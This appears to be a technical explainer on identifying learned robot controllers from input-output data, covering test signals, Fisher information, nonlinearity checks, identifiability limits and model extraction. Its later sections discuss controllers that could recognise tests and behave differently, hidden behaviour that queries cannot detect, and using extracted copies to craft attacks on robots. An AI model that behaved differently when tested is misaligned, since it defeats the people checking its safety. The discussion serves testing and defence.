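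Enqvist's Linköping University lecture course, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, compares other ways to handle feedback. One is to ignore the feedback and fit a model of the plant directly to the plant's input and output. This works however complicated the controller is and gives the most precise estimates, but it requires an accurate model of the noise. Another is to model the closed loop first, then use the known controller to solve for the plant. This works with a crude noise model, but errors in the assumed controller, including unmodelled limits on its output, carry over into the plant model.

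Nobody can remove a neural network by algebra in this way. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, instead build a copy of the controller into the fitted model. The method can then return only plants that the controller stabilises, and the engineer already knows that it stabilises the real plant. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) cautions that, for nonlinear loops, such indirect fitting greatly reduces the bias from feedback but doesn't eliminate it.

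Some properties of a controller cannot be identified even with good test signals at both the body and the commands. Cowan, Kiemel and colleagues (2009) showed in *Optimal motor control may mask sensory dynamics* that an optimal controller can cancel the dynamics of its own sensors. Suppose a sensor smooths its input x to give the reading m(t+1) = 0.8m(t) + x(t), and the controller applies u(t) = −k(m(t) − 0.8m(t−1)). The term in brackets equals x(t−1), so from outside, the sensor and controller together look like a plain gain with a one-step delay. A sensor with 0.3 in place of 0.8, paired with a matching controller, would look exactly the same.

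The number can be recovered only if someone disturbs or records the signal between sensor and controller. In people, a weak electric current applied to the balance organs can disturb this signal. Disturbing it is much easier in a robot, because the engineer can add a test signal to the network's inputs. This is a strong reason to ask a manufacturer for access to those inputs, even if it will not release the weights.

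### How varied the signal must be

A signal that enters at the right place can still be too simple. Engineers call a signal persistently exciting of order k if it is varied enough to determine k unknown coefficients of a linear model. This can be checked with a table of k rows, called a Hankel matrix, in which the first row is the signal and each later row is shifted by one more step. The signal passes if no row is a weighted sum of the others, a condition Sivaranjani and colleagues call full row rank.

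A constant signal has order 1, because each shifted copy is identical to the original. A sine wave has order 2, because every sample is a fixed combination of the two before it: u(t+2) = 2cos(ω)u(t+1) − u(t), where ω is here the angle the wave advances per step. With one sine wave, we can measure two numbers about a system, its amplification and its delay at that frequency. The sum of ten sine waves at different frequencies has order 20. A sequence of coin flips can reach any order if it runs long enough.

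When there are several inputs, all their copies together must be independent. The test needs at least (m + 1)k − 1 samples for m inputs and order k. For a robot with 12 motors and an order of 50, that is 649 samples, or 13 seconds at 50 samples per second. This is the minimum for a linear system without noise, so a real test should last much longer.

Even when all the inputs move independently, they can fail to excite every part of the plant. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) proves that an experiment on a linear system reveals only the part that its starting state and inputs can set in motion. For example, if a walking robot's arm hangs loose and no test signal moves it, the walking data will not reveal the arm's dynamics.

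### Standard signals

Most tests use one of four signals.

| Signal | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Step (a sudden change, then held) | Shows delay, overshoot and final value at a glance | Puts little power into high frequencies |
| Chirp (a sine wave of rising frequency) | Covers a chosen range, and a person can watch a resonance build up | Tests one frequency at a time |
| Random binary (switches between two levels) | Has the most power for a given amplitude limit | Its two levels conceal curvature in the response |
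| Multisine (a sum of sine waves) | Allows exact choice of frequencies, and repeats so that noise averages out | Has high peaks, so less power for a given limit |

If the signal must stay between −1 and 1, a binary signal has a power (mean square) of 1, a sine wave has 0.5, and a multisine whose peak is three times its root-mean-square value has 0.11. When noise is the main problem and the system is close to linear, the binary signal will usually give the most precise model.

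Chirps are popular in flight testing. Adiprawita, Ahmad and Semibiring (2008), in *Automated Flight Test and System Identification for Rotary Wing Small Aerial Platform*, generated one for a simulated small helicopter. Its frequency rises exponentially because slow responses take longer to observe. With typical settings, the first half of the test covers less than 12% of the frequency range.

Evers and colleagues point out that a short stretch of ordinary random noise, seemingly the simplest test signal, may by chance have almost no power at some frequency. Dividing output by input at that frequency then gives a wildly inaccurate value, which can spoil the average over many stretches. A multisine avoids this because the engineer sets the power at every frequency.

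### Designing a signal for the unknowns

Persistency of excitation determines only whether the unknowns can be estimated, while the Fisher information matrix measures how precise the estimates will be. The matrix is built from sensitivities, which are how much a small change in each unknown would alter each predicted measurement. Each entry is the product of a pair of sensitivities, summed over time and divided by the noise variance σ².

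In the cruise-control example, the sensitivity of the next speed to a is x(t), and its sensitivity to b is u(t). The matrix is therefore

F = (1/σ²) × [Σx², Σxu; Σxu, Σu²],

with a semicolon separating the rows. These sums are 7.71, −1.2 and 12, the coefficients that already appeared in the least-squares equations. According to the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased method can estimate a and b with variances below the diagonal entries of F's inverse. For noise of about 0.1 metres per second, this gives the uncertainties of about 0.04 and 0.03 quoted for that fit.

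Under the feedback u = −0.7x, the sensitivity to b is always −0.7 times the sensitivity to a. The matrix then has no inverse, so the data cannot determine a and b separately. Mao and He prove a general version: under a mild regularity condition, a parameter is unidentifiable exactly when its sensitivities are a weighted sum of those of the other parameters. If the engineer adds an independent signal d, the bounds become finite:

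variance of b ≥ σ²/Σd²

variance of a ≥ σ²(0.49/Σd² + 1/Σx²)

So the precision of b depends entirely on the energy the engineer adds. With σ = 0.1 and coin flips of ±0.2 for 100 steps, Σd² is 4 and the standard error of b is at least 0.05. Halving that bound requires doubling the amplitude or running the test four times as long.

Optimal input design means choosing the signal that makes F as favourable as possible, within limits on amplitude and time. Designers often minimise the sum of the variances, which is the trace of F's inverse. *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) applies F to nonlinear models and to exploration by a whole policy, and treats persistent excitation as the requirement that F be positive definite. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* emphasises that a test for control should be informative about the parameters that affect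 the controller's cost, so the other parameters need not be estimated as precisely.

Test design is circular for most models, because their sensitivities depend on the parameters the test is supposed to find. Engineers usually run a rough test first and use the result to design a better one. The theory is also incomplete, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) called the design of good test signals for a limited number of samples "quite open".

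A more basic objection is that the calculation assumes the right model class. When someone fits a flexible nonlinear model, random error in its parameters may matter less than its inability to match the system in regions without data. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an agent to choose inputs, within a fixed amplitude limit, that spread the samples evenly over the plant's states. Coverage is the natural measure of success here, and on two simulated or physical test systems the agent's samples were more uniform than those of the best existing design. The agent also learned to excite resonances, which lets a small input move a system a long way.

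### Checking for nonlinearity

A linear model always returns some answer, even for a system that is far from linear. Consider the response

y = u + 0.2u² + 0.1u³,

and apply a sine wave u = A cos(θ). The identities cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 and cos³θ = (3cos θ + cos 3θ)/4 split the output into a constant, a part at the original frequency, and harmonics at two and three times that frequency.

| Amplitude A | Apparent gain, 1 + 0.075A² | Constant, 0.1A² | Second harmonic, 0.1A² | Third harmonic, 0.025A³ |
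|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.075 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An amplitude sweep repeats the test at several amplitudes and checks whether the gain stays constant. Here the gain rises from 1.075 to 1.3, so the response isn't linear. The rise comes entirely from the cubic term. If the squared term were the only nonlinear one, the gain would be 1 at every amplitude and the sweep would not reveal the nonlinearity, so the harmonics are worth measuring as well.

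A random binary signal would do worse. The output is 1.3 at u = 1 and −0.9 at u = −1. A straight line with slope 1.1 passes through both points, so it would fit the data perfectly and the curvature would go undetected.

The classic test for nonlinearity is to look for harmonics of one sine wave, but *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) warns that this is not very robust, because the system's own dynamics can amplify or weaken the harmonics. The cruise-control car, for example, amplifies its fastest inputs about a twentieth as much as its slowest. A better test uses a multisine that contains only some of the odd multiples of a base frequency, such as 1, 3, 7 and 11. Squared terms add two odd multiples, so their effects appear at even multiples. Cubic terms add three, so their effects appear at odd multiples, including the omitted 5 and 9. A linear system would produce no output at the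 even multiples or the omitted odd ones.

Cubic effects also appear at the excited frequencies, where they mix with the linear response. *A nonlinear state-space approach to hysteresis identification* (2016) notes that the two can't be separated there, so odd distortions are potentially more harmful than even ones. In the example, cubic effects account for 0.075 of the apparent gain of 1.075. The output in the empty slots shows roughly how large such distortion is, but can't be used to remove it from the estimate.

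These tests are easiest to interpret when the engineer queries the network on its own, because without noise, any output at a frequency absent from the test signal must come from the network. In a closed loop, feedback carries the harmonics back to the plant's input, so the engineer has to correct for them.

*Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016) shows that a linear model can fit well and still mislead. The model was fitted to an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. It reproduced the output reasonably well for random inputs like those used in the fit, but failed completely for larger ones. Even within the original range, estimates from ten separate records scattered about one and a half times as widely as the standard formulas predicted, because those formulas treat leftover nonlinearity as noise.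 Error bars from a linear fit to a learned controller are suspect for the same reason until someone has measured the nonlinear distortion.

### Looking for the worst response

All of these signals are meant to produce a model that is accurate on average over the test inputs. Someone worried about a fall wants to know the largest response that any allowed input could cause, which may be much larger than the response to a typical input.

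The cruise-control loop with k = 3.5 illustrates the gap. Its pole is about −0.82, so x(t+1) = −0.82x(t) + w(t), where we suppose the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1 in size. A constant disturbance of 0.1 moves the speed by 0.1/1.82, or about 0.055 metres per second. If a coin flip sets the disturbance to +0.1 or −0.1 each second, the typical error is 0.17. But if the disturbance alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 every second, the error builds up to 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. For random flips to produce an error within 10% of 0.56, they would have to alternate about twelve times in a row, which happens roughly once in 2,000 seconds.

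Engineers can calculate the worst input for a linear model directly from its equation. No such formula exists for a neural network controlling a robot, so they use an adaptive search. They try a batch of pushes or commands, score each by a measure such as the robot's largest tilt, and generate the next batch by varying those that disturbed the robot most.

A fall found in this way proves that the controller can fail, at least on the simulator or robot where it happened, because anyone can replay the input. Not finding a fall is much weaker evidence that the controller is safe, since the search may have settled on a local peak, or the dangerous sequence may need a precise timing that no batch contained. A good fitted model helps because the engineer can search it with little effort and try only the worst candidates on the real system. But it can also mislead, since a linear model doesn't represent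 what happens when a foot slips.

The two kinds of data shouldn't be mixed carelessly. An adaptive search collects many near-copies of a few extreme events, so a model fitted to them will describe ordinary walking badly. The share of falls in the search also doesn't measure how often the robot falls in use.

### Testing within safe limits

Large signals give precise estimates and expose nonlinearity, but they can also break robots. The simplest protection is to stop the test when the robot nears unsafe behaviour. In the helicopter simulation of Adiprawita and colleagues, an autopilot held the aircraft steady on every axis except the one under test. If roll, pitch, yaw rate or altitude crossed a preset limit, the autopilot aborted the chirp, took over that axis as well and returned the aircraft to a hover. The recordings covered the frequencies well, but the fitted model matched the responses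 only qualitatively. Aborting also cuts off the data where the behaviour becomes dangerous, so the model is least reliable there.

A further difficulty with people is that the test can change the controller. Lee, Zhang and Hogan (2021), in *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance*, cite an experiment in which people's feedback gains changed with the size of the disturbance, and propose using only the natural sway of a person standing still. Their method compares the sway with itself at different delays, which removes the effect of sensor noise, and it recovered the right dynamics in simulation. But extracting the controller requires knowing the body's mechanics in advance.

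A network with memory may also respond differently after a few seconds of strong shaking, even if its weights are frozen. An engineer can check for this by applying the same small signal before and after a large one and comparing the responses.

Recent robotics research uses learning algorithms to choose the test signal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems*, Langschwert, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to excite a laboratory rotor rig, the Quanser Aero 2, and estimate three of its parameters. The reward penalized unsafe motion. Across ten training runs, the agent outperformed classical signals, with safety violations of 0.75%. That is probably tolerable on a bench, but a penalty only discourages violations, so an aircraft or a robot near people would also need a hard limit.

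Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) give the most convincing demonstration on walking robots in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*. They wanted to make a simulator match a real four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its own weight, and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The unknowns were the mass, centre of mass and inertia of the robot's main body, and how far its motors fall short of the commanded torque at high loads.

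In the first stage, the data came from existing policies and hand-designed motions. An algorithm tried thousands of parameter values in parallel simulations and kept those whose simulated motion stayed closest to the recording. The second stage used these rough estimates to calculate the Fisher information and search for the sequence of commands that minimised the trace of its inverse. The robot then carried out those commands, and the fit was repeated with the new data.

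Training an exploration policy from scratch can produce erratic movements, so Sobanbabu and colleagues searched only over the commands, such as speeds and gaits, given to a walking policy that already worked. The policy kept the robot upright while the commands made its motion informative. Controllers trained in the corrected simulator outperformed the baselines by 42–63% on real tasks such as precise jumps and weaving between poles.

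Like the studies by Langschwert and colleagues and Witmeur and colleagues, this one identifies a plant. It uses the learned policy to move the robot and estimates masses and motor limits. Much of the procedure would carry over to identifying the policy itself. An engineer would replace the physical parameters with those of a model of the closed loop and search for the commands that determine them. The rough first stage would matter even more, because engineers know in advance from physics which parameters a robot's body has, but they have no comparable guide to the form a model of its policy should take.

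## What can input and output data not settle?

Even perfect data may fit more than one model of a learned controller. This is harmless if the models always behave identically, but it matters a great deal if they agree on every recorded test and differ elsewhere, for example in how a robot reacts when it starts to fall.

### Different descriptions of the same behaviour

Suppose an engineer can read the cruise-control car's speed only through a gauge with an unknown scale, so the reading is y = cx. One second of extra pedal changes the reading by cb, then by acb a second later, then by a²cb. The ratio of successive changes gives a, and the first change gives the product cb, but no experiment with the pedal and this gauge can separate c from b. A car with b = 0.5 and c = 1 produces the same readings as one with b = 0.25 and c = 2.

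A parameter is structurally identifiable if noise-free data from a suitable experiment would determine its value uniquely. Here a and the product cb are structurally identifiable, but b and c individually are not. Calibrating the gauge would determine c, and therefore b. Models with several states are much more ambiguous, because an engineer can replace the state x by Tx, for any invertible matrix T, and adjust the other matrices so that every input still produces the same output.

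A parameter is practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data at hand determine it precisely enough to be useful. Suppose the pedal of the car with the calibrated gauge moves only 0.02 either side of its holding position for 100 seconds, with noise of 0.1 metres per second. Then Σu² is 0.04, so by the Cramér–Rao bound the standard error of b is at least 0.1/√0.04 = 0.5, as large as b itself. A stronger signal or a longer test would reduce this uncertainty, but neither would help with the uncalibrated gauge.

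Neural networks with different weights can also behave identically. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z) for any positive c, the neuron 3 max(0, 2x + 1) gives the same output as 6 max(0, x + 0.5). *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason why nobody can recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from its behaviour. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the behaviour unchanged (64 neurons have about 10⁸⁹ possible orders), as does adding a neuron that never contributes to the output.

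If a network reveals only its preferred option, and not the scores behind the choice, input and output data determine even less about its weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation* that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which is highest. These ambiguities don't matter for predicting behaviour, but anyone who wants to compare weights can remove much of the ambiguity with a convention, such as sorting the neurons and scaling each one's incoming weight vector to length one.

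A state that never affects the output, which engineers call unobservable, is also harmless. An example is a counter in the controller's memory that no action depends on. The risk is concluding that a state is unobservable because the tests did not show its effect. A motor's temperature may have no visible effect on walking until the motor overheats and shuts down. Measuring the temperature directly would settle whether it affects walking.

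### Behaviour at an untested point

Any finite set of queries fits more than one controller. Say an engineer has tested the controller u = f(x) at a thousand points, and x₀ is not one of them. Let r be smaller than the distance from x₀ to the nearest tested point. Then the controller

g(x) = f(x) + h max(0, 1 − |x − x₀|/r)

agrees with f at every tested point and differs from it by h at x₀, where h can be as large as we like. The extra term takes only three ReLU neurons, so g may be an ordinary network that is slightly larger than f.

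Jagielski and colleagues prove that if each input can take p values, some networks of depth two and width 3k require on the order of pᵏ queries to extract. One way to build such a network is to give each of k inputs a narrow bump of height one, add the bumps, subtract k − 1 and pass the result through another ReLU. The output is then zero unless all k inputs fall within their bumps at once. For eight of a robot's measurements, each recorded in 8 bits, pᵏ is 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a million queries per second, trying every combination would take more than 500,000 years.

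There is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce exactly this, but tests alone can't rule it out. A known Lipschitz constant would help, because it limits how much the output can change between tested points. To bound how often the controller fails, an engineer only needs to assume that the tests are representative. If the engineer draws 1,000 test situations independently from those the robot will meet in use, and the robot fails in none of them, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The hidden bump may still exist, but the robot would rarely encounter it.

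### Combination locks

A controller with memory is harder to test because the engineer has to search over sequences of inputs. Edward Moore studied this problem in 1956 in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives one of a fixed set of inputs, produces an output, and moves to a new state that depends on the input and the current state.

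Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently under another experiment. For example, the other machine could copy the first while counting the steps, then do something else once the experiment is over. A limit on the number of states excludes machines that can count that far. If we assume such a limit, and that the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will identify it.

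"Long enough" can be impractically long. The standard example is a combination lock, a machine that outputs 0 until its last 20 inputs match a secret code, and then outputs 1. With four possible inputs at each step, there are 4²⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion. Yet the machine needs only 21 states to track how much of the code its latest inputs match.

An engineer can try every code in about 1.1 trillion steps by overlapping the codes so that each new input completes a new one. This would take about 700 years on a robot that acts 50 times a second. It would take only 13 days on a simulator that runs a million steps a second, but about 37,000 years if the code were lengthened to 30 steps.

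The lock is hard to open because it gives no sign of progress. If it clicked after each correct input, the engineer could find the code one position at a time, in at most 80 tries. Similarly, the engineer can avoid an exponential search for bad behaviour if that behaviour gives some warning before it fully appears. Adaptive searches for falls depend on such warnings.

### Worst-case noise

Even a linear system can behave like a lock if the noise is free to take any values within a limit. Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems*, study systems with a finite impulse response, whose output depends only on the last N inputs:

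y(t) = h₁u(t−1) + h₂u(t−2) + … + h_N u(t−N) + d(t).

The engineer may choose any inputs between −1 and 1, and knows only that the disturbance d never exceeds δ in size. The error of an estimate is the sum of the absolute errors in its N coefficients, which equals the largest possible difference between the predicted and noise-free outputs for any allowed input.

Many sets of coefficients will be consistent with a recording, and the distance between the two furthest apart measures the remaining uncertainty. If the measurement noise can be as large as δ, no experiment can guarantee a distance of less than 2δ. For a system with N coefficients, Dahleh and colleagues prove that an experiment needs at least 2^(N−1) + N − 1 inputs to guarantee 2δ, and that 2^N + N − 1 are enough.

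| Inputs remembered, N | Fewest inputs that could suffice | Time at 50 inputs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 521 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 524,307 | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 536,870,941 | 124 days |

To illustrate the proof, let N = 3 and δ = 1, and let the coefficients be 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If the last three inputs are 1, 1 and −1, the response is 1.5, which is too large for the disturbance to cancel. If a test never includes inputs with those signs, or with all three signs reversed, the three terms never all have the same sign, and the magnitude of the response never exceeds 1. A disturbance could then cancel the response completely, and the engineer would record only zeros. The coefficients −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 fit those zeros equally well. The two sets are a distance of 3 apart, which is more than 2δ, so the test has failed. A successful test must include every pattern of N signs or its opposite,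 and there are 2^(N−1) such pairs.

Even when a less precise answer is acceptable, guaranteeing a distance within a factor K of the best requires a test whose length grows roughly as 2^(N f(1/K)), where f(α) = 1 − H((1 − α)/2) and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For K = 2, f is about 0.19. Dahleh and colleagues find this result as disappointing as the first, but how much it matters in practice depends on N. For K = 2, their formula gives a lower bound on the test length of about 24 inputs when N = 30 and about 240,000 when N = 100.

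The difficulty arises entirely from allowing worst-case noise. If the noise is independent and random with standard deviation σ, and each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then the estimate of each coefficient has a standard error of about σ/√n after n steps. This holds for any N much smaller than n.

However, *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* shows that some families of linear systems need exponentially many samples even when driven by random noise. These include systems whose states are weakly coupled and receive little excitation. For example, if a signal has to pass through ten links and each transmits a tenth of it, only one part in ten billion arrives. Measuring its effect to a given precision then takes 10²⁰ times as many samples as it would if the whole signal arrived. An input that acted directly on every state would avoid this.

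### Learning a network from queries

Bumps and locks are designed to be hard to learn. Researchers have also studied how hard it is to learn neural networks in general when the learner can choose the queries.

A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and extraction methods rely on this structure. Each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. For instance, the neuron 3 max(0, 2x + 1) outputs zero up to x = −0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the crease gives the ratio of the neuron's bias to its incoming weight, and the slope gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. These two values and the side on which the neuron is active fully determine its effect on the network's behaviour. Given outputs in double precision, Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks in practice, apart from ambiguities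 that don't affect behaviour.

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that a learner can extract a network in polynomial time by choosing inputs and observing the outputs, for networks with one hidden layer and for many with two. In polynomial time, the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than exponentially. The proof assumes that the weights are in general position, which roughly means that they contain no exact coincidences.

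Greater depth can make networks too hard for any efficient method to learn. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no polynomial-time learner can succeed on all ReLU networks of a certain constant depth, even if it can query them at any input. The learner's average error over typical inputs stays large, which is a much worse failure than missing one narrow bump. Such networks can compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. Related cryptographic results show that a network can have hidden behaviour that queries cannot detect.

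These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given kind, and a network trained to walk may be much easier to recover. Earlier practical attacks could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer. *Navigating the Deep (2025)* overcame this limit, and the main remaining obstacle to complete extraction is the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Recovering a network's parameters from queries is harder when the network returns only a label. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), some neurons are active for practically every input, and finding an input that switches one off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth. The paper also proposes a method for handling such neurons. Most robot controllers return numerical actions, so this obstacle applies mainly to agents that choose from a short list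 of moves.

A copy can closely match the original network's outputs and still have the wrong weights. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small networks from their labels, using privileged access to the originals' internals for some steps. Across 40 runs, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9–99.9% of new inputs. When the researchers withheld the original weights from the step that assigns signs to neurons, the signs became less accurate but the final agreement was still high. But agreement was only 56% and 58% for two networks that classify small photographs.

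An engineer would have to assume a shallow network in general position, or obtain the weights, to rule out the hardest cases. Even with the weights, an engineer can't settle every question about behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks with known weights always give the same output is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

### Long memory, continued learning and test recognition

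A ten-minute test of a controller with memory cannot show how it will respond after an hour. A useful assumption is fading memory, which means the effect of old inputs dies away at a known rate. For example, if the effect shrinks by 1% at every step, less than 1% of it remains after 459 steps, or about nine seconds at 50 steps per second. Tests somewhat longer than that would reveal nearly all the effects of past inputs, though the engineer would still need to choose suitable test inputs. Alternatively, an engineer who can set the memory directly can treat it as another input.

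Continued learning is a different problem, because the controller may have changed since the engineer tested it. If the cruise control's gain k rises steadily from 1 to 2 during a test, a fit that assumes a constant gain will return some value in between, which was correct for only a moment. The test itself may cause some of the change, since the controller learns from the test inputs. Freezing the weights prevents these changes.

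A known limit on how fast the controller learns would also help. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the cruise-control loop becomes unstable when k reaches 3.8. If k starts at 1 and can't rise by more than 0.01 an hour, the loop will remain stable for at least 280 hours, so the engineer knows when to repeat the test.

A controller that can distinguish tests from ordinary use is more troubling. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. That software was written by a person, but a network could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. For example, if a walking robot's controller trained partly in a simulator with unusually clean sensor readings, it might learn one gait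 for clean readings and another for noisy ones. Tests in that simulator would then reveal only the first gait.

To rule this out, we would have to assume that nothing in the network's inputs distinguishes a test from normal use. An engineer can look for evidence against that assumption by training a classifier to tell recordings of tests from recordings of normal use. If the classifier succeeds, the network could in principle make the same distinction. Failure would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

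The most informative tests use large, varied signals, which are also the easiest to recognise. Small signals added during normal operation are harder to notice.

### Same behaviour, different purpose

An engineer who has identified a controller perfectly may still not know what it is for. In control theory, answering that question usually means finding a cost function that the controller minimises, and there is rarely only one. Rudolf Kalman posed this problem for linear systems in 1964, and it is now known as inverse optimal control.

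Consider the cruise-control car with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and a controller with k = 1, so that u = −x when the driver has commanded the cruising speed. Let the cost in each second be

m(u + x)² + p[x² − (0.9x + 0.5u)²],

where m is positive and p is zero or positive. Since 0.9x + 0.5u is the next speed, the term in square brackets equals x(t)² − x(t+1)². When we add it up over time, everything cancels except x(0)², provided that the speed error eventually dies away. The controller can't change x(0), so it can reduce only the total of m(u + x)², and the best it can do is u = −x. Every such choice of m and p therefore leads to the same controller.

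Some of these cost functions suggest quite different purposes. With m = 2.25 and p = 5, the expression is 3.2x² + u², which balances speed errors against pedal movements. With m = 1 and p = 0, it is (u + x)², which penalises only departures from the rule u = −x, not speed errors themselves. We could not determine from any recording of this car which cost function the designer had used.

The two objectives would produce different gains if the controller were optimised again for a car with b = 1, whose pedal is twice as sensitive. The best gain would fall to about 0.71 for 3.2x² + u² but stay at 1 for (u + x)². A network with frozen weights would keep its old gain in either case, so the ambiguity matters mainly for predicting what a controller will do after it adapts, or what the same training would produce for a different physical system.

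Observing how a controller adapts to several plants would narrow down the possibilities, and so would assuming a form for the cost function. If the cost function has the form qx² + ru², a gain of 1 on this car implies q/r = 3.2.

For larger systems, that kind of assumption has to be much stronger. A gain from 12 states to one motor consists of 12 numbers, but a general quadratic penalty on 12 states has 78 adjustable weights. A trained network also may not minimise any simple cost, because training may stop early or settle on a local optimum.

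### What extraction experiments have recovered

Despite these limits, researchers have made good copies of small controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In computer security, such copying is called model extraction, and the researcher plays the attacker.

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, began with approximate knowledge of the plant and the training reward. Before observing the controller, they searched for every set of weights at which training might have stopped because small changes no longer improved the reward. The search produced 2,047 candidates for an 11-parameter network that controlled a pendulum.

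They then observed the real controller for 150 steps and discarded every candidate whose action was off by more than 0.04 at any step. Over 25 runs from different starting conditions, between 1 and 13 candidates remained, averaging about 4. In a second task, in which a car must climb out of a valley, the number fell from 9,136 to an average of about 6.

In one run of the car task, three candidates matched every observed action to within the tolerance of 0.55. When the researchers compared them with the real controller across the whole range of positions and speeds, one exceeded the tolerance. The tolerance was loose, since actions in the standard version of the task range only from −1 to 1.

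Sajid and colleagues prove that at least one of their candidates is close to the real controller everywhere, which observations alone could never establish. Their proof relies on strong assumptions: the controller has no memory, the attacker knows the network's architecture and sees its exact inputs and outputs, training has reached an optimum, and the attacker's errors about the reward and the plant have a known limit. The experiments also used constants estimated from data, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. The method samples the possible weights on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of weights, so it would not extend directly to a network with thousands of them.

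Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, assumed an attacker who knew much less about the controller. The attacker could run the agent in its normal environment and see the states and actions, but did not know its architecture or training algorithm. They trained 50 agents with each of five common algorithms, then trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of actions. On CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, the classifier was right 82% of the time on average. They then used the identified algorithm to train a copy by imitation.

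The best copies matched the original's reward. For one of the algorithms, PPO, the copy and the original gave very close probabilities to each action on 97% of states. A new agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the original, so knowing the task and the algorithm was not enough to reproduce the agent's behavior without observing it. Copies trained with the wrong algorithm rarely earned high rewards.

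Chen and colleagues also copied agents that contained a watermark, a set of prescribed actions in five states that never occur in normal operation. Owners use such watermarks to prove that someone has stolen their agent. The copies performed as well as the originals in normal operation but didn't reproduce the watermark. This helps a thief, but a safety tester who examined only the copy would miss the prescribed actions, even if they were dangerous.

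A good copy also helps someone who wants to make the original fail. An attacker who can slightly alter a robot's sensor readings can use the copy's weights to calculate which alterations have the greatest effect, test as many as necessary in private, and use the best ones on the real robot. Jagielski and colleagues note that more of these attacks transfer to the original when the copy matches it closely. Chen and colleagues found the same for agents that play the video game Pong, where attacks transferred better from models trained with the same type of algorithm as the target.

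Behzadan and Hsu (2019) showed in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* that an attacker could copy an agent by imitation and use the copy to attack it. Later work needs less access. The method in *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang et al., 2024) copies control policies without access to their environment or knowledge of their input range. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) prepares attacks from recordings of safe behaviour, without querying the controller. Even so, a 2025 survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes extraction attacks on reinforcement-learning agents as limited compared with those on other networks.

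Owners can make their controllers harder to copy. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) describes training a group of policies that all perform nearly as well as possible, but whose combined demonstrations are useless to an observer who tries to imitate them. A defence like this would also hinder an independent safety tester who relied on the same recordings. The tester would need the owner's help to learn which policy was acting at each moment.

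## Can a neural network that makes a robot walk be summarised by a linear model?

Software that steers a walking robot around furniture must predict how the robot will respond, and how soon, when told to walk at half a metre per second. It can do this without a copy of the network that moves the legs. In *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tried to make these predictions with four short linear equations, which they fitted to the closed loop from commands to movement.

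### The Cassie experiment

Cassie is a life-size two-legged robot with ten motors and four joints that move only through springs. Its full equations of motion have 20 degrees of freedom and change whenever a foot lands or lifts off. The main policy in the study had two hidden layers of 512 units, plus an encoder that read the last two seconds of the robot's states and actions. The policy produced target positions for the ten motors. It was trained with reinforcement learning to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed, body height and turning rate, and the measured outputs were the same four quantities.

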